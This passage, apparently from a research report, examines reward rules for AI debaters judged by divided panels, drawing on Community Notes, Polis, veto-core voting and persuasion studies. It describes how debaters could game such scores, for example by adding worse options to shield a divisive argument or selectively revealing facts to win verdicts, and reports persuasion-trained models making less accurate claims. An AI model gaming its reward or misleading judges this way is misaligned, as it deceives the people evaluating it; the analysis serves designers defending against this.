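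Andreou and Sirivianos tested this dependence by refitting their model without notes on COVID-19 or the war in Ukraine and comparing raters' new positions on the main axis with their original positions. The correlation was 0.63, which means many raters had moved noticeably. Some of that movement is probably noise, since the second fit used far fewer ratings and only weakly determined the direction of its axes.

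The organizer has a similar influence in Polis. The median organizer in Gelauff's study wrote 23 statements before voting began, and these opening statements made up 17.6% of the final list in the median consultation. Of the votes on them, 29% were disagreements, compared with 17% for statements by participants. Since the map is built from disagreement, the opening statements may have a disproportionate effect on it.

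The axis can also measure a division the designer never meant to bridge. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in Japan and Brazil it partly tracked attitudes towards elites and institutions. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) warn that a model with more axes might start to bridge differences over writing style, tone or humour. The same could happen on a single axis if style divided a panel more than politics did. Debaters would then earn rewards for pleasing judges with different tastes in style, such as whether they like jokes.

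### Drift as debaters adapt

Training makes this more likely, because it changes the items that judges rate. If debaters learn that partisan arguments score badly and stop using them, more cases will look like Cases 3 and 4, which contain no information about anyone's viewpoint. The remaining disagreement may be about length or tone, and the axis will shift towards those differences as new verdicts accumulate. Once the axis no longer separates Left from Right, partisan arguments can score well again.

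This is a prediction from how the method works. Keeping old verdicts for longer would slow the drift, but judges' opinions change too, so very old verdicts eventually misplace judges. A designer could watch for drift by regularly including a few old debates with known divisions and checking that judges still split over them the same way.

### Judges who shape their own position

If judges aren't asked to label themselves, they can't give a false label, but they can still influence where the model places them. A learned position depends entirely on past ratings, so judges who plan ahead can choose ratings that produce the position they want. A coordinated group could make its members look like opponents and then have them all approve the same item, which the model would count as agreement between opposed groups.

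Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated this kind of manipulation on past data. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the publication threshold with fewer than ten added ratings. The simulation covered only the core model, without the other safeguards that X uses to detect coordinated raters, so the live system should be harder to manipulate.

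X has since added a defence based on random sampling. It asks a random selection of contributors to rate a note, then recalculates the note's score from their ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't publish the note. Members of a coordinated group can still build up the rating records they want, but they can no longer count on being asked to rate the note they care about. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if each contributor had a 1% chance of selection, a group would need 100 times as many accounts.

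Debate designers can easily get much of this protection by assigning judges at random, because they normally decide who judges what. If 20 people in a pool of 1,000 are working together, a random panel of 100 will include two of them on average. Random assignment also gives the model better data. On Community Notes, people mostly rate notes they come across while using the site, so an account's followers are more likely to rate notes on its posts.

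Sampling does not correct a false position, though. If the pool is small or the group makes up much of it, the group's members will still reach the panel looking like opponents of one another.

### Fixing the axis before any debate

The alternative is to learn the judges' positions from a separate ballot and then keep them fixed. Before the first debate, every judge votes on a few dozen short statements about public questions, and the designer runs matrix factorization or clustering on those votes alone. Later verdicts affect the debaters' scores but never the groups. In *Opinion Group*, the Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, accepts an even simpler method, defining groups by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements.

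A 28-statement ballot solves the cold-start problem and takes about four minutes at the pace of a typical Polis session. Every judge can vote on every statement, so there are no missing votes to fill in. Debaters can't shift the axis by changing their arguments, and debates held months apart use the same groups, which makes their scores easier to compare.

A test by Andreou and Sirivianos comes close to showing whether frozen positions are useful on a new topic. They learned raters' positions from eight topics, froze them, and used them to predict ratings of notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. Compared with a model that ignored viewpoint, positions on one axis reduced the typical prediction error by 13% for COVID-19 and 8% for Ukraine. Adding a second axis, the subject of the next section, improved the predictions considerably. So viewpoints carry over between topics, but one axis misses a good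 deal of what predicts ratings. These raters also had much longer records than a short ballot would provide, so positions learned from a ballot would probably predict less accurately.

The drawback is that the designer again chooses the questions, much as with the issue surveys in the previous section. Judges can also answer the ballot dishonestly, and sampling raters for each debate won't reveal this.

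For a panel that will see only a few debates, the ballot still looks like the better choice, because there will be too few verdicts to estimate the judges' positions from those alone. Learning from verdicts makes more sense for a standing pool whose members judge dozens of debates. Even with such a pool, a designer could start with a ballot, keep checking whether the frozen positions predict how judges vote, and hold a new ballot when they no longer do.

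## More than one line of division

A ballot of a few dozen questions usually divides judges along more than one line. The same judges may split by party over taxes, by religion over abortion and by region over farm subsidies. A designer who wants debaters to appeal to judges across all these divisions has to decide how many to score, and whether to score them one at a time or in combination.

### Cross-cutting and reinforcing cleavages

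Two cleavages reinforce each other when they divide people in nearly the same way, as when a person's party is a good guide to their religion. They cross-cut when both sides of one contain a similar mix of people from each side of the other. Most pairs fall in between.

The difference matters most for the divisions that a designer leaves out. Suppose half of the judges are on the Left and half on the Right, half are secular and half religious, and a debater's score is the support rate in the less supportive party. One argument would win 62% of every group. Another, which mocks religious belief, would win 90% of secular judges but only 40% of religious ones.

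| | Left | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument with 62% everywhere | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Mocking argument, if each party is half secular | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Mocking argument, if the Left is 80% secular and the Right 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

When the party and religious cleavages cross-cut, each party contains the same share of offended judges, so the mocking argument wins. When they reinforce each other, most of the offended judges are on the Right and the score drops to 50%, so party is a fair proxy for religion. A debater can neglect any cleavage that the score omits, and is penalized least when that cleavage cuts across the ones the score includes.

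### Six groups or eight cells

A designer can reduce this problem by adding cleavages to the score, in one of two ways. If the cleavages are party, religion and region, each divided in two, scoring each cleavage separately gives six overlapping groups, and every judge belongs to three of them. Scoring every intersection, such as religious judges on the Left in the north, gives eight cells, and every judge belongs to one. The number of cells grows quickly, so five two-way cleavages make ten groups but 32 cells.

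Separate scoring is cheaper, but it can miss a combination of traits. Imagine an argument that treats secular conservatives and religious progressives as hypocrites, read by a panel with equal numbers in each cell:

| | Secular | Religious | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Right | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Every party and every religious group gives it 60%, but only the cells show that half of the panel mostly rejects it. Patterns this extreme are probably rare, but training a debater on each cleavage separately would reward it for finding them.

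### Why the lowest of many groups looks so low

Each cell contains few judges, so its measured support rate is noisy. If 96 judges assess an argument whose true support is 60% in every possible group, the groups don't really disagree. Their measured rates will still differ by chance, and a score based on the lowest rate will reflect whichever group's rate happened to come out lowest.

We can calculate the effect exactly. If X is the number of supporters in a group of n judges, and there are g separate groups, then:

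expected minimum = (1/n) × the sum, for k from 1 to n, of P(X ≥ k)^g

The power g is there because the lowest group has at least k supporters only if every group does. For eight cells of 12 judges, the terms that matter are these:

| Supporters out of 12 | Chance that one cell has at least this many | Chance that all eight do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| 5 | 94.3% | 62.4% |
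| 6 | 84.2% | 25.2% |
| 7 | 66.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 0.1% |

Adding the last column to the terms for one and two supporters (both almost 100%) gives about 4.8 supporters out of 12, or 40%. In three debates out of four, support in at least one cell falls below half, even though 60% of the people that cell represents would side with the debater.

The expected minimum is roughly the true rate p minus a multiple of the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). The multiple is 0.56 for two groups and 1.42 for eight. When p is 60%, two groups of 48 have a standard error of 7.1 points, so the expected minimum is 60 − 0.56 × 7.1, or about 56%. Eight groups of 12 have a standard error of 14.1 points, which gives 60 − 1.42 × 14.1, or about 40%. Scoring the three cleavages separately gives a higher minimum than the eight groups do, about 53%, because each of the six groups still has 48 judges.

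Low scores do harm mainly because they don't lower every argument equally. By the standard of its worst cell, the argument with 60% in all eight cells is better than one with 45% in one cell and 75% in the other seven. But any of the first argument's eight cells could score low by chance, while only one of the second's is likely to come last. With 12 judges per cell, the second argument's expected minimum is about 43%, which is higher than the first's. On average, the score therefore favors the argument that neglects one cell, even though the designer added that cell in order to protect it.

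### Larger panels, shrinkage and confidence bounds

More judges would help. With 384 judges, the argument with even support moves ahead, by about 50% to 45%, but raising its expected minimum back to 56% takes about 2,400 judges, 25 times the original panel. A designer could get the same numbers by averaging each cell over 25 debates with fresh judges before taking the minimum, although this scores the debater's general record rather than any one argument.

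Shrinkage pulls each cell's rate towards the rate for the whole panel:

adjusted rate = w × cell's rate + (1 − w) × panel's rate, where w = n / (n + c)

The constant c sets how many judges a cell needs before its own verdicts count for more than the panel's. The Community Notes model uses a similar constant. Goyal and colleagues show that the model divides a note's total by the number of ratings plus a constant, which keeps notes with few ratings close to zero.

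If c is 12, for illustration, w is one half, and the expected minimum for the argument with even support rises from 40% to 50%. But shrinkage makes the comparison between the two arguments worse. The uneven argument has 71% support across the panel, so its score rises to 57%, and its lead grows from three points to seven. Shrinkage corrects the exaggerated gaps between cells partly by bringing back the pooled vote, and it can hide a small cell's real objection.

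The third remedy is to score each group by a lower confidence bound, a figure that the group's true support probably exceeds. If 60% of a group of 48 side with the debater, the bottom of a 90% confidence interval is about 48%, compared with about 37% for a group of 12. This stops a debater from earning a high score through a few lucky verdicts, but it lowers the scores of small cells even further.

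A designer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms could reverse the test and penalize a debater only when a cell's support is clearly below half, which in a cell of 12 means two supporters or fewer. An argument with 60% support in every cell would then trigger a penalty in about 2% of debates. But a cell with true support of 30% would trigger one only about a quarter of the time.

For a panel of around 100 judges, scoring two or three lines of division separately seems most sensible. The designer can still check the cells over many debates for signs that debaters are exploiting one of them.

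Real cells also differ in size, and the smallest has the most erratic support rate. If a cell has three judges and true support is 60%, there is a 35% chance that at most one of them sides with the debater. The smallest cell will therefore often determine the score, and a debater trained on the minimum over all cells will learn to avoid offending that cell's judges. It may drop a sound point that the other 93 judges would have found useful.

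### Two shortlists in the Israeli-Palestinian dialogues

Konya and colleagues ran into this problem when choosing which of the peacebuilders' statements might represent common ground. Their first shortlist used each statement's lowest agreement rate in any demographic group. The groups could be defined by age, gender and religiosity as well as by side of the conflict, and one low rate was enough to exclude a statement that bridged the main divide. Many of the rates were also partly predictions, because participants had voted on only some of the statements and software filled in the rest, so one bad prediction about a small subgroup could remove a useful statement.

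They responded by making a second shortlist with the Community Notes model. They kept statements with a factor close to zero and an intercept close to 2, which is about as high as their scale allowed. A statement went forward if it was on either list.

This lenient rule suited a shortlist because the participants still had to vote on the results. For that final vote, the organizers went back to three groups, the sides of the conflict. A debate designer could similarly use many groups to find arguments worth investigating and a few large ones to set the reward. Using the either-list rule for the reward would be riskier, since a debater would need to exploit only the weaker of the two tests.

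### More axes in the factor model

The same question arises when a model learns the groups. In the earlier example with politics and religion, a model with one axis sorted Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev by religion and did not capture their politics. A model with a second axis can represent both. Each judge and each item gets a second factor, and the model adds the product of the judge's and the item's second factors to its prediction. It can then attribute a partisan argument's support to the first axis and a religious argument's support to the second, so neither counts as broad appeal. Andreou and Sirivianos got better predictions with a second axis, which suggests that it captures a real division.

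Goyal and colleagues argue for keeping a single dimension. They report that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in recorded votes in the United States Congress, and that a second has been negligible since the early 2000s. They also point out that a typical Community Notes rater scores fewer than 1% of notes. With so little data per person, extra dimensions may fit noise, which makes every other estimate less reliable, including the intercept.

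The point about sparse data is strong, but the figure from Congress is a weaker guide to a panel of ordinary judges. Members of Congress vote under pressure from their parties, while the public's economic and cultural views are only loosely related. Sparse data is less of a problem when the designer learns judges' positions from a ballot that every judge completes. A 28-question ballot might support two axes if the questions cover both divisions.

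Selvam and colleagues considered extra axes as a defence against coordinated raters, since a group would have to spread its accounts across more kinds of disagreement. X still uses one axis, which they think works because it captures the main political division. They also warn that extra axes may pick up style or humour, so a designer should check any new axis against the judges' answers on the subject it is meant to measure, such as religion.

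### The proportional veto core

All of these methods start by identifying the divisions among judges. The proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, instead protects every possible group of judges without defining any in advance. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a definition of common ground for AI-written statements.

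Each judge ranks all the available arguments. Any set of judges, called a coalition, can block an argument if there are enough others that they all prefer to it:

share of arguments that the whole coalition prefers > 1 − coalition's share of the judges

A coalition of 40% of the judges can block an argument if they all prefer the same 61% of the arguments to it, whereas a coalition of 10% would have to agree on more than 90% of the arguments. The core is the set of arguments that no coalition can block, and Moulin proved that it always contains at least one argument.

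As a small test, suppose all 60 Left judges rank the three arguments from the running example by the Left's support rates (one-sided, strong but uneven, even), and all 40 Right judges rank them by the Right's (even, strong but uneven, one-sided).

- The Right judges all prefer two of the three arguments to the one-sided one. Two-thirds is more than 1 − 0.4, so they block it.
- The Left judges all prefer two of the three to the even argument. Two-thirds is more than 1 − 0.6, so they block that.
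- Each side prefers only one argument to the strong but uneven one. A third is less than either limit, so it survives as the only member of the core.

The labels are there to help the reader follow the example. The calculation uses only the rankings, so it would produce the same coalitions if the judges had divided by religion or by some trait the designer had never thought of.

It looks wrong, though, that the Left blocks the even argument for being its last choice when 62% of Left judges side with it. Rankings record the order of the arguments but not whether a judge found any of them convincing. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four options in which the only option in the core is one that nobody approves. Two voters approve each of the other three options, but the remaining voter ranks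 it last and can block it alone.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) uses approvals as well as rankings, and does not count voters towards blocking an option they approve. In the running example, only about 23 Left judges reject the even argument. To block it, they would have to prefer more than 77% of the arguments to it. They don't, so it survives. On the Right, 34 judges reject the one-sided argument. They need to prefer more than 66% of the arguments to it, and they prefer two-thirds, which is just enough to block it. This version keeps the even argument and the strong but uneven one, which seems a better answer. It still blocks the options in Halpern and colleagues' example, because the voters who block them disapprove of them.

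Another way to avoid naming groups is to measure how divisive each argument is and penalize the most divisive ones. *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2026) examines several measures that use only rankings and proves that some reasonable-looking requirements for them conflict. One simple measure is the variance of an argument's position in the judges' rankings. In the running example, the variance is 0.96 for both the one-sided argument and the even one, so it doesn't distinguish them.

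### How the core compares with Schulze voting

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea against the Schulze rule, which is based on head-to-head majorities. If one option beats each of the others, it wins, however strongly a minority objects. In the running example, the Schulze rule would choose the one-sided argument, which beats either rival by 60 votes to 40. The Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on, uses this rule to choose among its drafts.

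For each of six topics, the researchers had a language model write statements for 100 fictional people and rank all the statements as each person would. They gave the voting rules only 20 voters and 20 statements. One rule, veto by consumption, always picks a statement from the core of that smaller set. Under it, all voters "eat away" at their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed, and the last statement left wins.

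The researchers then checked each winner against all 100 voters and statements. They measured its critical epsilon, which is roughly the share of voters one would have to ignore in every coalition before no coalition could block the winner. A value of zero means the statement is in the full core.

| Topic | Veto by consumption | Schulze | Random statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0008 | 0.0108 | 0.0609 |
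| Electoral College | 0.0000 | 0.0040 | 0.0108 |
| Healthcare | 0.0003 | 0.0030 | 0.0082 |
| Policing | 0.0003 | 0.0040 | 0.0103 |
| Environment | 0.0000 | 0.0033 | 0.0108 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0072 |

Veto by consumption did better on every topic, but it was designed to do well on this measure, and Schulze's average winner was never much more than one percentage point from the core. The gap was widest on abortion. The bigger concern about Schulze is its worst-case behavior. For example, it can choose an insult if a slim majority prefers it.

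The same study gives a reason not to rely on a language model to predict which statements will bridge a divide. When all the voters were conservatives, statements on abortion that a GPT model wrote without information about the voters averaged 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random choice. Giving the model descriptions of the voters cut the average to 0.11, while veto by consumption scored 0.001.

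### What the core needs from a debate

The core gives a minority no protection in an ordinary debate between two sides. With two options, a coalition can block one only if it contains more than half of the judges, so the core is the majority's choice. Blocking an option takes more than a third of the judges when there are three options, and more than 5% when there are 20. To protect a small minority, a designer would therefore need many arguments on the same question and judges with the time to compare them.

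Where those arguments come from also matters. Suppose someone adds a fourth argument to the running example, so bad that every judge ranks it last. The Right now prefers only two of the four arguments to the one-sided one, which is less than the 60% it needs, so the one-sided argument survives. A debater that can submit its own alternatives could therefore protect a divisive argument by adding worse ones. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the source of the options acceptable, and suggest using a fairly neutral language model or statements drawn from the voters' own views.

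Even with a good set of options, the core may contain too many of them. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, show that with random rankings, few options and many voters, it contains half the options on average. The designer then needs a second rule to choose among those. Ianovski and Kondratev also note that protecting the minority suits a peace settlement better than the election of a president. A settlement that 40% find unacceptable is unlikely to stop the violence, whereas a president chosen to satisfy a minority would struggle to govern if 60% opposed them.

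Protecting minorities can also make the result worse for everyone else. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of voting rules that runs from very little minority protection to the full veto core. It treats each voter's dissatisfaction as a distance from the winner and compares the total with the total under the best possible choice. With the least minority protection, the total is at worst three times as large. With the full core and m options, it is at worst 2m − 1 times as large, which is 5 for three options and 39 for 20. Typical results should be much better, but the full core's worst case grows as the designer adds the options that smaller groups need for protection.

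A debater scored this way would try to avoid being ranked at the bottom by any large bloc, and would gain little from being anyone's favourite. It could not safely ignore a division the designer had overlooked if one side was large enough and its members agreed about which arguments were better.

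## Final agreement or change of mind

The rules described so far score final agreement, so a judge who agreed with the debater all along counts as much as one who has just changed sides. The alternative is to score belief change, or how far judges' views have moved.

For a group of judges, the main measures are:

- final agreement = support after the debate
- change in percentage points = support after − support before
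- change in log-odds = ln(odds after) − ln(odds before), where odds = support / (1 − support)

The odds are the number of judges in favour divided by the number against, so 50% support gives odds of 1 and 90% gives odds of 9. On the log-odds scale, multiplying the odds by a given factor always adds the same amount. A rise from 90% to 93% therefore counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%, since both multiply the odds by roughly 1.5.

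In the running example, the Left starts at 60% and the Right at 30%:

| | Final agreement (Left, Right) | Change in points (Left, Right) | Change in log-odds (Left, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided argument | 95%, 15% | +35, −15 | +2.54, −0.89 |
| Even argument | 62%, 58% | +2, +28 | +0.08, +1.17 |
| Strong but uneven argument | 90%, 50% | +30, +20 | +1.79, +0.85 |

If the designer scores each argument by its result in the group where it does worst, the even argument wins on final agreement, with 58% against 50% for the strong but uneven one. The strong but uneven argument wins easily on change, with +20 against +2, because the even argument hardly moves the Left.

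The choice between final agreement and change of mind matters much less if the designer averages the groups. The average before the debate is 45% regardless of what the debater says, so subtracting it lowers every argument's score by 45 points without changing the ranking. The same is true of a pooled vote. For arguments on the same side of the same question, starting opinions affect the ranking only if the rule singles out a group, as the worst-off rule does, or if the scale is curved.

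Averaging changes in log-odds favors the one-sided argument here. Its average change is +0.83, compared with +0.63 for the even argument, although its average gain in percentage points was smaller (+10 against +15). The order reverses because the same change in percentage points is a larger change in log-odds when it happens closer to 0% or 100%. The one-sided argument's rise from 60% to 95% on the Left multiplies the odds by almost 13, while the even argument's rise from 30% to 58% on the Right multiplies them by about three. A designer who wants to discourage appeals to one camp should be wary of averaging log-odds.

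### The case for scoring change

The argument for scoring change of mind has three premises: a debater's reward should depend on what the debater contributed, final agreement includes support that was already there, and agreement measured before the debate shows what judges would have thought without it. If all three hold, the designer should subtract agreement before the debate from agreement after it.

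The premise about contribution is reasonable for training a debater, but less convincing when the aim is to find a policy or joint statement that both sides can accept. Someone drafting a peace agreement would care that 58% of the Right accepts it, and much less about how many accepted it last week.

Final agreement includes support that existed before the debate. In the running example, 48 of the 100 judges agree with the debater's side before anyone has spoken. The harm depends on how the designer assigns sides. If each debater gets the popular side half the time, the advantage evens out over many debates and mostly adds noise. If debaters can pick their sides, scoring by final agreement rewards them for picking the popular one. The models that Carro and colleagues tested often did something similar when they had information about the judge's outlook.

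The weakest premise of scoring by change of mind is that judges' earlier answers show what they would have thought without the debate. Judges may answer carelessly, misunderstand the question or lie, and some of the change between their two answers has nothing to do with the quality of the arguments.

### Pooling evidence requires a starting point

A more formal argument also supports recording starting opinions. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, asks what a group should believe if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If they all started at 50%, each has seen evidence for the hypothesis, and a group that combines this evidence should end up above 70%. If they all started at 90%, each has seen evidence against it, and the group should end up below 70%. The final opinions are the same in both cases, so the starting opinions are also needed to work out what the group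 should believe.

For n people who share a starting opinion and have independent evidence, Dietrich's formula can be written in odds:

group odds = (product of everyone's final odds) / (starting odds)^(n − 1)

Each person's final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of that person's evidence. Multiplying the final odds of all n people together includes n copies of the starting odds, so the formula divides out n − 1 of those copies.

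Suppose two people both end at 75%, which is odds of 3. If they started at 50%, the group's odds are 3 × 3 / 1 = 9, or a probability of 90%. If they started at 90%, the group's odds are 3 × 3 / 9 = 1, or 50%. The group should adopt their shared opinion only if they started at 75%, and so learned nothing.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum:

group log-odds = starting log-odds + everyone's changes in log-odds added together

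For an individual who updates rationally, the change in log-odds measures exactly how much the evidence counted. If people start from different opinions, the same calculation works for the group once it has chosen a single starting point, for instance by averaging their initial opinions.

This is hard to apply to a debate because the judges have all read the same transcript, so their evidence isn't independent. If 100 judges moved from 50% to 75%, the formula would give odds of 3^100 to 1, as if each judge had found separate evidence. When everyone has the same information, Dietrich points out, there are good reasons to adopt an opinion they all share. Dietrich also considers the usual methods of pooling final opinions more suitable when the aim is fair representation, or when people disagree because they interpret shared information differently. Both situations are common in political debates.

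The formula also describes an individual's confidence in a claim that is either true or false, whereas a support rate is a share of people. The argument shows that we can't measure how persuasive a debate was from a judge's final opinion, but not that a panel's score should be the sum of its members' changes.

### Debates decided by the swing

In the American live debate series Intelligence Squared, the audience votes for, against or undecided before an Oxford-style debate and again afterwards, and the side whose share grows more wins. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), a study of 108 of these events, gives the example of a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", in which the For side gained 20 points and the Against side gained five. Both sides can gain because undecided people make up their minds.

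Final agreement would often have picked someone else. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared debates, finds that the side with more support at the start usually had more at the end as well. It lists the vote shares for six debates, and in all six the side with the larger final share lost on the swing:

| Motion | For and Against, before | For and Against, after | Larger final share | Larger swing |
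|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe spaces are dangerous | 57%, 25% | 56%, 35% | For | Against |
| Preserve net neutrality | 60%, 23% | 60%, 31% | For | Against |
| Legalize assisted suicide | 63%, 11% | 67%, 22% | For | Against |
| Break up the big banks | 35%, 19% | 48%, 39% | For | Against |
| Cutting the Pentagon's budget is a gift to our enemies | 20%, 58% | 29%, 66% | Against | For |
| The GOP must seize the center or die | 63%, 14% | 65%, 28% | For | Against |

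These six debates were chosen because the swing conflicted with another criterion, under which a side wins if it converts a larger proportion of both the undecided and its opponents. They are therefore not a random sample. In the debate on safe spaces, the For side converted 44% of its opponents, lost 26% of its own supporters to the other side, and did better among the undecided. Its share still fell by a point because it started with many more supporters than opponents, so it lost more people to the other side than it converted.

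The same thing happened in a 2023 debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. In *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, Munk Debates (2023), the Canadian series that staged it, reports that the audience still backed the motion at the end and only 3% had changed their opinions. It nevertheless gives the win to the side opposing the motion, on a three-point swing.

### The advantage of starting unpopular

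If swings measured only the quality of the arguments, a side's initial popularity wouldn't predict whether it gained. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this point in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). He argues that when the teams are evenly matched on average, an audience that arrives split 30 to 70 should on average leave with the same split.

Audiences don't seem to behave that way. In *Why Refuse To Debate* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson looked at the results of 27 debates and found that the side with less support at the start almost always gained a lot. In *Winning a Debate*, the For side lost on the swing in six of the seven debates where it began with at least 60% support, although Against sides that began with very high support showed no such trend. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* on Bet On It that, at the extreme,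 a position nobody holds at the start can't lose.

One explanation is arithmetic. Suppose both debaters are equally good and each converts 20% of the people who disagree with them. If 60% of a group agrees with a debater at the start, that share drops to 56%, because the debater has more supporters to lose than opponents to win over. If 30% agrees at the start, the share rises to 38%. In the running example, a debater no better than its opponent would seem to have gained eight points on the Right and lost four on the Left.

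The size of this advantage seems to depend on the subject. Open to Debate (formerly Intelligence Squared's American series) published an analysis of 119 of its debates, which found that popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it, most of all in debates on science and technology. In politics and economics, popular positions were about as likely to gain support as unpopular ones. So the problem may be smaller for the questions on which opposed groups of judges matter most, though live audiences choose to attend and are not typical.

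A designer could try to correct for this by dividing each gain by the room left for it:

scaled change = change / (1 − support before) for a gain, or change / support before for a loss

As a share of the possible gain, the even argument's 28-point gain on the Right is 40%, and its two-point gain on the Left is 5%. But this measure can overcorrect. When *Winning a Debate* judged sides by the proportions they converted, those that started with at least half the votes nearly always won.

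When there are many debates on each question, a better correction is to compare a debater with others who argued the same side of the same question before similar judges. If the others typically bring the Right from 30% to 38%, a debater who brings it to 58% has done 20 points better. This comparison removes the effects of both the side's popularity and the drift towards the middle, and it doesn't require measuring the judges' views before the debate.

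### Unreliable first readings

Careless answers create another kind of false movement, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose 100 judges are evenly divided and each has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box each time they answer. Of the 50 who appear to agree at the start, 45 really do and five don't. If we ask those 50 again with no debate in between, about 41 will say they agree. Without anyone changing their mind, support has dropped from 100% to 82% among apparent supporters and risen from zero to 18% among apparent opponents.

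This is a serious problem if the designer sorts judges by prior belief and then measures change from the same answers, because every debater will seem to win over opponents. The designer can avoid it by sorting judges by party, or by using one question to form the groups and another to measure change. Persuasion researchers also use control groups. In Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, some participants rated a claim before and after a conversation about an unrelated topic, which shows how far ratings move on their own.

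Judges can also misstate their starting view on purpose. In *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, Epstein, who directs a debate series called the Soho Forum, explains that voters can do this by voting against their own side the first time and for it the second. Before one December debate, someone on the Negative side published a post suggesting this, and the Negative side won by 2.43 points. Epstein found no real evidence that the post had influenced the outcome, but he called the result open to question. He thinks most voters are sincere, and he treats any margin below five points as a tie. Of the series' first 60 debates, 14 had margins that small.

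A panel is smaller than most audiences, so a few such votes matter more. In the running example, 12 of the 40 Right judges agree with the debater at the start. If four of them pretend not to, the Right's starting support falls to 20% and the even argument's gain rises from 28 points to 38. Under final agreement, these four would gain nothing by lying, because the debater already had their votes. Hiding the question about starting views in a long questionnaire, as suggested earlier for prior beliefs, would make this kind of lying harder.

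Judges' answers can mislead even when they are honest. Caplan lost a debate on the motion "Let Anyone Take a Job Anywhere". He argued on Econlib (2013) that many people had first voted for it to show that they were pro-immigration, and that the debate then persuaded them to take the words literally. Caplan admits that this explanation is convenient for the losing side, but a precise question would reduce the risk that people interpret it differently before and after the debate.

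### Models trained to change minds

Several research teams now optimize language models to change a listener's opinion, and their work gives some idea of what AI debaters would learn from such a reward. But these models mostly face a listener without an opponent to expose their mistakes.

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small models to persuade other models that started out opposed to a claim. They used the scaled change described above as the main reward, measured after each of the persuader's turns. They asked the listener about both the claim and its opposite and combined the answers, because language models sometimes agree with both. This training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average shift from 11.8 points to 14.6, but also made its arguments more repetitive. A version that also predicted the listener's objections, and how strongly the listener held them, reached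 17.5 points. Compared with the original model, this version more often looked for common ground, conceded points and answered objections in advance, and it relied less on emotional rhetoric.

A designer hoping for bridging arguments would welcome those habits, but the results from human listeners are less reassuring. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, trained a model to predict how far each reply would change a person's opinion and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. For two open Llama models, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It also made them produce about one more checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Instructing a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods seem to have been a by-product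 of packing in more claims.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how to influence a decision by choosing which information to reveal. The persuader's reward in training is its utility from the listener's final stance minus its utility from the listener's starting belief. With this training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to listeners it hadn't trained with.

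If a judge updates rationally and knows how the debater selects its facts, no selection can raise the judge's belief on average, but selection can still win the debater more yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose a judge gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and sides with the debater at 50% or above. A debater that reveals everything wins 30% of such debates. A debater that reveals just enough to leave the judge at 50% in six debates out of ten, and at 0% in the other four, wins 60% of them, although the average belief is still 30%. Asking judges for a number from 0 to 100 and scoring the average change removes this reward for withholding information. An opponent who points out what is missing might also remove it.

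A debater trained to change the minds of simulated listeners could also learn tricks that work only on them, because they don't update their beliefs as people do. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate how human various listeners seemed. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and ordinary simulated listeners scored about 64. A deliberately naive persuader moved the ordinary simulated listeners in its favour, but not a listener designed to keep track of its own beliefs.

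### How large the changes are, and how long they last

A single conversation with an AI can now change political opinions substantially. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

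The larger figure is the better guide for debate, since judges agree to read arguments on a chosen topic, whereas 40% of participants in the covert condition never encountered the subject. An opponent who answers back should reduce the effect, and a later section reports before-and-after results from AI debates. Persuasiveness also varies by model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a large swing may reflect a difference in persuasiveness between the debaters.

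Much of the change in opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's favourable account of social media shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained after three weeks. Some of the fading can happen within the conversation. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message and found that about half barely changed their minds, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then partly returned to their original view.

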